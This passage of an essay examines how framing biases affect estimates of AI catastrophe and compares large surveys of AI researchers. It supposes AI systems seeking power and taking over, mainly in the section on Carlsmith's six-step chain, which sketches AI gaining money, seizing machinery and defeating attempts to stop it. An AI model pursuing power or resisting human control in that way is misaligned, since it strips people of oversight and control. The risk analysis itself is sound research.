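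Tversky and Koehler tested whether people give high estimates because they assume that an experimenter who mentions something must think it likely. They had people take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Everyone knew that the number was arbitrary, but the average answers for the ten digits still added up to more than 100%.

People give too little weight to possibilities that a list doesn't name. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis and two infections before "none of the above". Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while doctors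 with the long list gave the same set of illnesses a total of 69%. The doctors with the short list also put gastroenteritis at 31%, about twice what the others gave it.

Leaving possibilities out of a description can change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and headache to 148 medical students and asked whether they would order a brain scan. 20% of the students wanted the scan when the description named only sinusitis as a possible cause, and 32% did when it also named four more serious causes. Both versions stated that many diagnoses were possible, so the longer one added no facts about the patient.

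Someone can therefore raise or lower an estimate of AI risk by choosing which possibilities to spell out. Asking separately about engineered viruses, automated warfare and escaped AI will probably give a higher total than asking about AI catastrophe as a whole. Asking about "some other disaster that we haven't thought of" will probably give too low a figure, which is a problem for AI because nobody has seen its worst failures. A critic can also lower the estimate of catastrophe by listing all the ways things might turn out fine.

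People's probability estimates seem to be more consistent when a question has only two possible answers. Redelmeier and colleagues asked some students for the chance that a heart patient would survive a stay in hospital, and others for the chance that he would die. The answers, 78% and 21%, added up to 99%. But when they divided the same patient's future into four periods and asked a separate group of doctors about each, the answers added up to 164%. The researchers suggest breaking down the alternatives as finely as the possibility you are worried about before comparing them.

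### Do people underrate undramatic deaths?

The best-known evidence about undramatic dangers comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), which covered 41 causes of death in the United States. In one experiment, students saw pairs of causes and chose the one they thought killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose strokes. On average, the students thought accidents killed about 25 times as many people as strokes.

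In another experiment, people estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. One group knew that about 50,000 people died in motor vehicle accidents, and here are some of its average estimates:

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
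| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, including homicide. Lichtenstein and colleagues then compared causes of similar frequency. Relative to the others, people tended to overestimate sensational deaths, such as homicides and tornadoes, and underestimate quiet ones, such as asthma and diabetes. Newspaper coverage seemed an obvious explanation, since the local paper reported about ten times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. Warning a new group of students about these influences and telling them to resist them made no clear difference.

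The part of this finding about drama is weak, although the finding entered the textbooks. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the original data together with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that used the same causes of death. The media overplayed dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's estimates showed the same distortion only in the American data from the 1970s. The combined data favoured no distortion in people's estimates by about seven to one. However, Pachur compared only the order in which people ranked the causes, so the analysis could have missed subtler exaggerations.

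The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among those they knew did predict their estimates. If people judge AI risks the same way, they would give more weight to harms that have already affected someone they know, such as losing work to a machine, and less to harms that have no victims yet. This is a guess, since the studies weren't about AI, but it fits the evidence better than the popular view that people simply believe whatever the news makes exciting.

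### Chains of steps and alternative routes

Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging a future by its scenarios goes wrong in a second way. People tend to overrate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps and underrate one that could come about by any of several unlikely routes. The arithmetic is easy to check. If a disaster needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the disaster is

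0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

Every step in that story is likely, but the story as a whole probably won't come true. Now suppose that a disaster could happen by any of five independent routes, each with a 10% chance. It fails to happen only if all five routes fail, so its probability is

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 41%

Each of the five routes in the second case is unlikely, so someone who examines them one at a time could dismiss them all. Together they still pose a greater risk than the coherent story in which every step is probable.

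People worried about AI can overestimate the probability of a detailed takeover scenario. Their critics can refute one scenario after another and underestimate the chance that at least one of the many possible scenarios will happen. Optimists can also overestimate the chance that a plan with several necessary steps will work. If a safety plan needs all five of its safeguards to hold, and each has an 80% chance of holding given that the others do, the plan probably fails. If any one safeguard would be enough and their failures are unrelated, the chance that they all fail is only about 0.03%.

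Correlation between the steps can change these answers a great deal. Suppose you think governments are equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. If they are careful, each of the five steps to disaster has a 60% chance, and if they are careless, each is certain. The average for each step is still 80%. But the chance of all five is 8% with careful governments and 100% with careless ones. The average of those is 54%, well above the 33% you get by treating the steps as independent.

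A common cause makes a long chain of steps more likely, but it makes disaster less likely when any one of several routes could lead to it. Suppose each of the five routes has no chance of leading to disaster in a careful world and a 20% chance in a careless one, again averaging 10%. The chance that at least one leads to disaster is then 34%, compared with 41% if the routes were independent, because the dangerous routes tend to open together.

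### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a chain of this sort in a 2022 report to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Power-seeking AI here means AI that gains influence or resources in ways its makers did not intend. Each probability in the chain assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
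|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build very capable AI that makes plans and understands the uses of power | 65% | 65% |
| Developers have good reasons to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it look safe enough to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Nearly everyone permanently loses power to AI | 40% | 5.4% |
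| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the overall figure to more than 10%, which doesn't require a large change to any one step. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps would raise the total to 12%, and subtracting ten would lower it to 1.8%. Two people who disagree only mildly about each step can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of nearly seven.

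Setting out the steps in an argument about a risk helps protect readers from accepting it just because it makes a good story, since they can question each step. But splitting a danger into many steps can also make it look less likely than it is. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The usual example is Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination.

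One cause is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Suppose an event is practically certain, but someone splits it into ten steps and gives each a 90% probability because they aren't comfortable going higher. Multiplying those probabilities gives 35%. Splitting the same event into twenty steps would lower the estimate to 12%.

The same could happen inside Carlsmith's argument. Someone might split the fifth step, at 40%, into four smaller ones: AI gains money, then gains control of important machinery, then defeats attempts to stop it, then keeps what it has won. To agree with the original 40%, the four would have to average about 80%. A cautious reader might give each 70%, perhaps without noticing that this disagrees with Carlsmith. The whole step would then get 24%, and the final figure would drop from 5.1% to 3.1%.

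It is also hard to properly imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Estimating the fourth step's probability means imagining a world in which capable AI exists, companies badly want to use it, and safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look fine. Someone who pictures today's companies and today's AI instead will probably give too low a number. Carlsmith's multiplication is correct as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps.

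An estimate based on a chain of steps leaves out every route to the outcome that skips one of them. Carlsmith's 5% covers catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. It is not an estimate of the total risk from AI, because it excludes, for example, a war fought with AI weapons under human control and any catastrophe after 2070.

A sceptic who multiplies the steps and gets a low probability may still be right, because several of the steps may really be doubtful. One useful check is to build a second chain that leads to the opposite outcome. If someone lists five steps to disaster and five steps to avoiding it, and gives each step a probability of 80%, each chain comes to about 33%. One of the two outcomes has to happen, so the totals should add up to 100%, but they add up to only about 66%. Either some of the steps were not necessary or some of the probabilities were too low.

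### Percentages or "1 in X"

Wording can also change an estimate, even without an added story or step. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about the chance of human extinction from AI. Some answered in percentages. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A drop of exactly six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

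Most of the thresholds in arguments about AI policy lie between those two numbers. At the 0.1% threshold from the earlier example, a government would buy the precaution if it relied on the percentages but not if it relied on the odds. The low answers don't necessarily reflect what people really believed. The graduates had just read about lightning and may have picked a number of similar size, just as the people who thought about percentages may have picked a small whole number. Lichtenstein and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when people who started from 50,000 road deaths gave higher estimates for most other causes of death than people who started from 1,000 electrocutions.

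The experiment changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which mattered. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed showing people common events in the "1 in X" form, such as 1 in 2 for a coin toss. If estimates went back up, that would mean the original examples had lowered them.

Katja Grace, who runs large surveys of AI researchers, doubts that the result undermines their answers. The surveys' typical estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power is 5%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that researchers who meant 0.0001%, but felt they had to give a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5%, and it would be odd if they had all meant tiny numbers. Grace adds that the effect has been seen only once, and that people who had thought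 a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of people who hadn't.

The first of these points addresses rounding but not anchoring, in which people take the format as a hint about what size of number is normal. Someone with no clear estimate could easily settle on 5% because it sounds like a small percentage. The last point is better evidence, since people who think about a risk for years ought to come across the examples of lightning and lotteries. But they may think about it for years because it already worries them.

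An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among its tournament participants because many of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts across many subjects, are used to handling probabilities. Another commenter replied that a weaker effect could still be large. A drop of three orders of magnitude would be a thousand times smaller than a drop of six, but it would still turn 5% into 1 in 20,000.

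### Do catastrophe stories crowd out present harms?

El Louadi and other critics believe that vivid stories about human extinction draw attention away from biased software and lost jobs. In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this idea with three survey experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits.

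The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe anyway. So worrying more about one danger does not seem to require worrying less about another, at least over the few minutes of an online survey.

Money and legislative time are more limited. A foundation that spends a million dollars on preventing AI takeover can't spend that money on auditing hiring software, even if its staff care about both. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't test that kind of competition, or the effect of reading about extinction every week for years. But they are good evidence against the most common version of the critics' argument, that frightening headlines make the public stop caring about present harms.

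### Would experts do better?

Many of these experiments used students, who know far less about strokes than AI researchers know about AI. But expertise did not help much when psychologists tested it. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 specialists in internal medicine to rank symptoms by how likely particular patients were to have them. For a woman with a blood clot in the lung, the list included partial paralysis, which is rare with that condition, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, which is common. On average across the problems, 91% of the doctors ranked the combination as more likely than the rare symptom. Nearly all of those asked had understood that a patient with a listed symptom could have others too.

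Statistical training helped only when it was obvious what to compare. Among doctoral students in decision science at Stanford, 85% ranked "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller" when the two appeared in a list of eight statements. In a simpler version that presented the two statements directly, only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake, compared with 82% of undergraduates. Doctors who learned about their errors in a group discussion were mostly surprised and dismayed, and didn't try to defend them.

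AI researchers are probably in a worse position than the doctors, who see many patients with blood clots and find out which symptoms they have. Nobody has ever checked a forecast of human extinction against the result. Researchers also tend to see one scenario at a time, as the forecasters in Istanbul did, without a less detailed version beside it to help them notice the mistake. People running surveys or expert panels could supply that version by asking the same participants about AI catastrophe in general before asking about any particular way it might happen.

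## What large surveys of AI researchers found

Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

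In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only 3% named existential risk. They present this as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

Both results can be right, because the chance of a harm and its place on someone's list of worries are different things.

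### Chance and priority

If every AI researcher gave extinction a 5% chance and named whichever harm seemed most likely, nobody would name extinction. Similarly, if you asked a hundred homeowners what worries them most about their house, most would mention the damp, the boiler or the mortgage, and perhaps three would mention fire. Their answers wouldn't measure how likely a fire is, and most of the other 97 probably pay for fire insurance.

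The AI Impacts respondents had priorities much like those of the UCL respondents. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 people how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of these, 86% thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Next came the manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian control (73%) and worsening inequality (71%). A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals was not in the top five, even though the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%.

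A person who sees a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad, but worries most about hype, still has unusual priorities. They may think the danger is far away, or that they can do nothing about it. They may also have written 10% only because a form asked for a number. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations, because neither team asked the same people for both a probability and their greatest worry.

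The two figures also have different uses. The C/L rule for deciding on precautions requires a probability, so it works with AI Impacts' 5% but not with UCL's 3%. However, the 5% doesn't show what researchers would want a government to work on first.

### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences or in one journal. It found 20,066 email addresses and sent an invitation to each. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views about catastrophe had no obvious reason to respond more than others. Respondents received $50 for about 16 minutes' work.

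Nearly everyone who took part in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) answered two questions about disaster. For one, they assumed that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The other was picked at random from three questions about extinction. The paper gives the medians and means of the answers.

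| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes this | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Chance that AI advances cause this within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

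The median estimate was 10% for extinction caused by an inability to control AI, but 5% for extinction caused by AI advances in general. The first estimate is too high relative to the second, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same mistake when they judged a break in diplomatic relations more likely if it was paired with an invasion of Poland. Different people answered each version of the survey question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have raised the estimate.

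The lowest mean, 9%, came from the question that listed four other outcomes alongside the extremely bad one. *Support Theory* would predict this too, since people give a possibility less weight when they see its alternatives listed. The questions also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate this effect.

Newspapers simplified the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of early January 2024 as variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But three of the four questions also covered severe and permanent disempowerment, and the fourth covered anything "extremely bad". Katja Grace acknowledges in the AI Impacts FAQ that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the 5%. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and her impression is that AI researchers commonly worry more about those.

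The 5% median for extremely bad outcomes is the same as in AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys, although the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that a different team asked much the same question in 2019 and got a median of 2%.

### Could worried people have skewed the result?

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts reached for Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) answered any questions. A reader objected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

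A moderate response bias could lower the survey's median, but only a very large one could make the worried researchers a very small minority. In the survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only 41% of all researchers, and the true median would be below 5%. The same twofold bias would reduce the share giving at least a 10% chance from 38% to 23%.

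Grace has several reasons to doubt that the bias was large. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit in protest when they saw the survey's subject. The median was also 5% among people who had hardly thought about the subject before, which is good evidence against campaigners having produced the result by responding in large numbers.

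This is weaker evidence about sceptics who recognised AI Impacts and deleted the email. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they had declined. Only twelve used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, like support for slowing AI down. Twelve people out of thousands are too few to show how common this was.

The team also looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Women, people in industry and highly cited authors were less likely to take part. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of the chance of disaster, and that women were too small a share of the field to change the overall results much.

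Critics also object that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, paid for the survey. Grace replies that funding for such surveys is easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce bias while trying to bias the results for a funder. This is a fair answer to the suspicion of tampering, but shared interests could more easily affect the choice of questions. A group less interested in extinction might not have asked about it in four ways.

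### How UCL arrived at 3%

The UCL team randomly selected 99,516 people from about 165,000 who had posted work in four AI-related categories of a large online archive of research papers since 2020. The sample included people who build AI, scientists who use it as a tool, and social scientists who study it. The team offered no payment.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Of those 7,595 people, 5,318 finished. The team analysed the answers of 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited. Only 3,718 of them wrote anything in reply to the question about their greatest worry, so the 3% who named existential risk come to roughly 126 people.

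Respondents could write whatever they liked, and the researchers then sorted the replies into 51 categories by hand, with up to three categories for each reply. Here are some of them:

| Category | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
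| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3% figure depends on how the team categorized replies. The team counted "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as existential risk. It classified a reply about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI becomes more capable under disempowerment, although AI Impacts' extinction questions explicitly include permanent and severe disempowerment. A reply about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it is aligned with our interests was classified under alignment and control.

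Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI and disempowerment add up to 10.4%. The share of people who mentioned at least one could be lower, because some replies may have had several of these labels. The total also includes some people who weren't thinking of catastrophe, such as the one who called AGI "the most interesting one". Even so, reporting that up to 10% of researchers were most worried about advanced AI or its control would have produced a different headline. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Karanam did most of the coding and says that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

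Anyone who merges categories on one side should do the same on the other. The four categories about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) cover nearly 25% of replies. Some of these replies may also concern catastrophe, since a fear of terrorists with an engineered virus would probably count as malicious use. Karanam notes that few respondents specified the misuse they had in mind. However the categories are grouped, most researchers' greatest worry was something other than losing control of AI.

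The researchers were also positive about AI overall. 87% thought its benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% thought the risks are greater. In a separate survey of the British public, those figures were 57% and 28%. But researchers and the public chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

### The teams' criticisms of each other

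O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science, and leaves no room for people who would frame the risk differently. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

AI Impacts published the spread of answers, which is very wide, so the complaint about hidden variety is only partly fair. 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Asking people only for their greatest worry can hide just as much variety, because it leaves out their second and third.

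The complaint about framing is stronger. The AI Impacts questionnaire mentioned extinction, while UCL's open question did not. The UCL answers are therefore better evidence of what researchers think about unprompted, but poor evidence of how seriously they would take extinction if asked about it.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace criticizes the UCL survey's methods. Grace compares its 4% response rate with AI Impacts' 15% and says the UCL team reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. Grace also calls the team's choice of people to survey opaque and questions why it dropped 20% of completed surveys.

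Grace made these criticisms before the 2026 paper, when the team had published only a first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The later paper answers some of them. It describes how the team chose which authors to survey, and explains that the analysis included only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond, but they don't estimate how much this affected the results.

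The teams also count responses differently. AI Impacts' 15% response rate excludes addresses that bounced and includes people who answered only one question. Dividing finished surveys by emails sent gives about 13% for AI Impacts and 5% for UCL. AI Impacts also did more to check who had not responded.

### The same future, 69 years apart

AI Impacts' respondents gave much less consistent answers about when advanced AI will arrive. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116.

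An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but it was 69 years later. At least one of the forecasts must be badly wrong, and a policymaker who had seen only one of them wouldn't know this.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. People who answered about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common kind of answer was a computing or mathematical job. Picturing a particular person's work may have made full automation seem harder. Another possible cause is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that no major disruption would hold science back.

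The forecasts also depended on the format of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of an event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. For machines that can do every task, answers in the first format implied a 50% chance within 17 years, compared with 34 years for answers in the second.

Changing the format doubled the estimated wait, and naming loss of control doubled the median estimated chance of extinction. These effects are small compared with the millionfold change in the Forecasting Research Institute's "1 in X" experiment, but large enough to make a single figure from any of these surveys unreliable. A median of 5% is evidence that researchers don't consider the risk negligible, but it is weaker evidence that they put it at 5% rather than 2% or 10%.

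In the AI Impacts surveys, the 50% date for machines that can do every task was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Most of that change happened in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. These results don't fit well with the worry that experts always say advanced AI is a comfortable distance away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes such a pattern, in which forecasters put AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked, though it notes that the evidence comes from a small dataset.

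### Important, but no more urgent

AI Impacts also asked respondents whether one anticipated risk was a real problem. They read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI might pursue its goals in ways that ruin things people care about. Russell compares this outcome to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Researchers call the task of preventing such outcomes the alignment problem.

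AI Impacts reports that 54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important problems in the field, while only 5% said it was "not a real problem". But when asked how valuable it was to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI, 31% said more valuable, 39% said as valuable and 30% said less valuable.

Many researchers therefore accept that the risk is real, in the sense that it could do great harm, but not that it deserves more effort now than other work. That can be reasonable. Of the respondents, 57% thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI, and someone might expect early work on a hard problem to achieve little, or to become useless once the technology changes. The survey didn't ask for reasons, so we can't tell whether respondents had thought this through or were just putting off something that felt remote.

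Seventy percent of respondents said that society should give AI safety research higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. The question defined safety research broadly, as any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so the result doesn't show support for research on extinction risk in particular.

Most respondents (55%) said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. Many of those researchers must also have given disaster a sizeable probability themselves. The question didn't specify whose concerns it meant, or which ones, and respondents may have been thinking of killer robots in films. People can also fear a real danger for bad reasons, just as someone who is afraid of a flight because of a dream may still be on a plane with a faulty engine.

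In UCL's survey, 5.4% of respondents said their greatest worry was people misunderstanding AI, and 5.1% named hype. Both answers were more common than existential risk.

Respondents were more sceptical about power-seeking, the key step in Carlsmith's argument. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each one in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below 50%. This fits an overall estimate of 5% or 10% for disaster better than certainty or dismissal, since AI systems would still have to seek power and then succeed.

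In 2023, respondents to AI Impacts' survey had no clear preference about the speed of progress. 35% said they would feel most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly over the next five years, and 38% said faster. Opinion may have shifted by November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The figures don't measure a change precisely, because one survey asked what speed would make researchers most optimistic and the other asked what to do about frontier AI.

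### What other surveys add

O'Donovan and colleagues summarise three other surveys of experts. In one of them, a 2025 study of 2,352 AI scientists, Luye Bao and colleagues grouped people by how they saw risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw both as high, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive, and 10% were sceptical. The scientists' answers agree with AI Impacts' finding that the same person often feels both hope and fear, and the survey didn't rely on estimates of extinction.

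The Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the American public. The experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, surveyed 475 people for a panel on the future of AI research. Among respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Someone who doubts that scaling will produce AGI could still expect it to arrive by another route.

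The wording of a survey question can affect the results as much as the choice of group. In a 2022 survey of 327 natural language processing researchers, mentioned by Grace and colleagues, only 36% agreed that it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In AI Impacts' survey, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The groups and the disasters differed, but some researchers may also give a 5% chance to something they wouldn't call plausible. If so, counting how many experts find a catastrophe "plausible" will make them seem less concerned than their probabilities do.

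### How the forecasts for mathematics turned out

Some of these researchers' forecasts about what AI will be able to do can already be checked, unlike their estimates of extinction risk. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about 39 tasks. Respondents gave most of them at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, but they expected advanced mathematics to take much longer. VentureBeat reported that they gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems good enough for top journals within 22 years (by about 2045), and of solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27 years (by about 2050).

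On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds. The solution came about 24 years before the date by which the survey gave a 50% chance of one.

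AI Impacts' definition requires AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans" after receiving a list of problems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the proof may not strictly meet the definition. However, the survey counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, so AI may have reached the milestone some time before September 2026.

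The milestone for publishable theorems is harder to score, because it requires AI to prove such theorems routinely and to come up with them itself. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (October 2026) note in "Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math" that OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6. One of these, described in Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate answers. AI had clearly learned to prove important theorems, two decades earlier than forecast. But people had posed that conjecture, so the proof doesn't show that AI can come up with good theorems itself.

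A forecast of a 50% chance by 2050 isn't refuted just because the event happens in 2026. What matters is how much chance it gave to such an early date. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance over 27 years would imply that the chance within the first three years was

1 − 0.5^(3/27) ≈ 7%

The respondents didn't give a constant yearly chance, so this is only a rough guide. It suggests the Navier–Stokes proof should have surprised them about as much as a one-in-fourteen event. That counts against the forecast but doesn't prove the forecast was unreasonable.

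Mathematics is also a hand-picked test of the forecasts. It suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, and people are scoring the mathematics forecasts now because progress was so dramatic. The same respondents expected AI to take 17 years to be able to install the wiring in a new house, and that forecast may prove accurate. A fair score would cover all 39 tasks. Researchers haven't always revised their forecasts in the same direction. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, respondents in 2023 gave later dates for 15.

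These errors weaken one common reason for setting anticipated risks aside, which is the belief that the systems involved are decades away. Anyone who based that belief on the 2023 survey now has less reason to hold it, at least for abilities as easy to check as mathematics. The errors don't show that a 5% chance of disaster is too low, because someone who misjudges when a machine will prove theorems may still be right about whether it will be safe.

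AI Impacts has since published the results of its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The researchers answered well over a year before the Navier–Stokes proof, so even the earlier dates they gave don't reflect it.

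## How discipline, employer and exposure shape judgements of risk

A survey's median depends on who answers it. If company engineers and university biologists judge the same danger differently, a survey that reaches more engineers will get a different result. Field-of-origin effects are differences in judged risk that go with a person's discipline, training or type of employer. Researchers have documented them best for technologies older than AI.

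### Nuclear waste and chemicals

*Politics and Scientific Expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) reports a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste and other environmental risks. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not agreed to them. Whatever their field, people at universities or in state and local government saw more nuclear risk than people who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories.

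These differences were statistically significant, but in a survey this big even small differences can be. With 500 people in each of two groups, a gap of an eighth of a standard deviation would be significant. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the more worried group would be the more worried of the two only about 54% of the time. So knowing that someone is a physicist may tell you very little about their views. Discipline matters more when a government fills a whole committee with physicists, because small leanings in the same direction don't cancel out.

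Scientists have most room to disagree like this when the evidence is thin. *From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) describes a long dispute over how much cancer small doses of radiation cause. Some scientists thought that doses below a certain threshold do no harm, some that harm is proportional to the dose, and some that small doses are disproportionately harmful. Many supporters of nuclear programmes said the proportional model exaggerated the danger, while critics said the model understated it. In 2005 a National Academies committee concluded that the evidence had grown stronger for the proportional model, which both sides had disputed.

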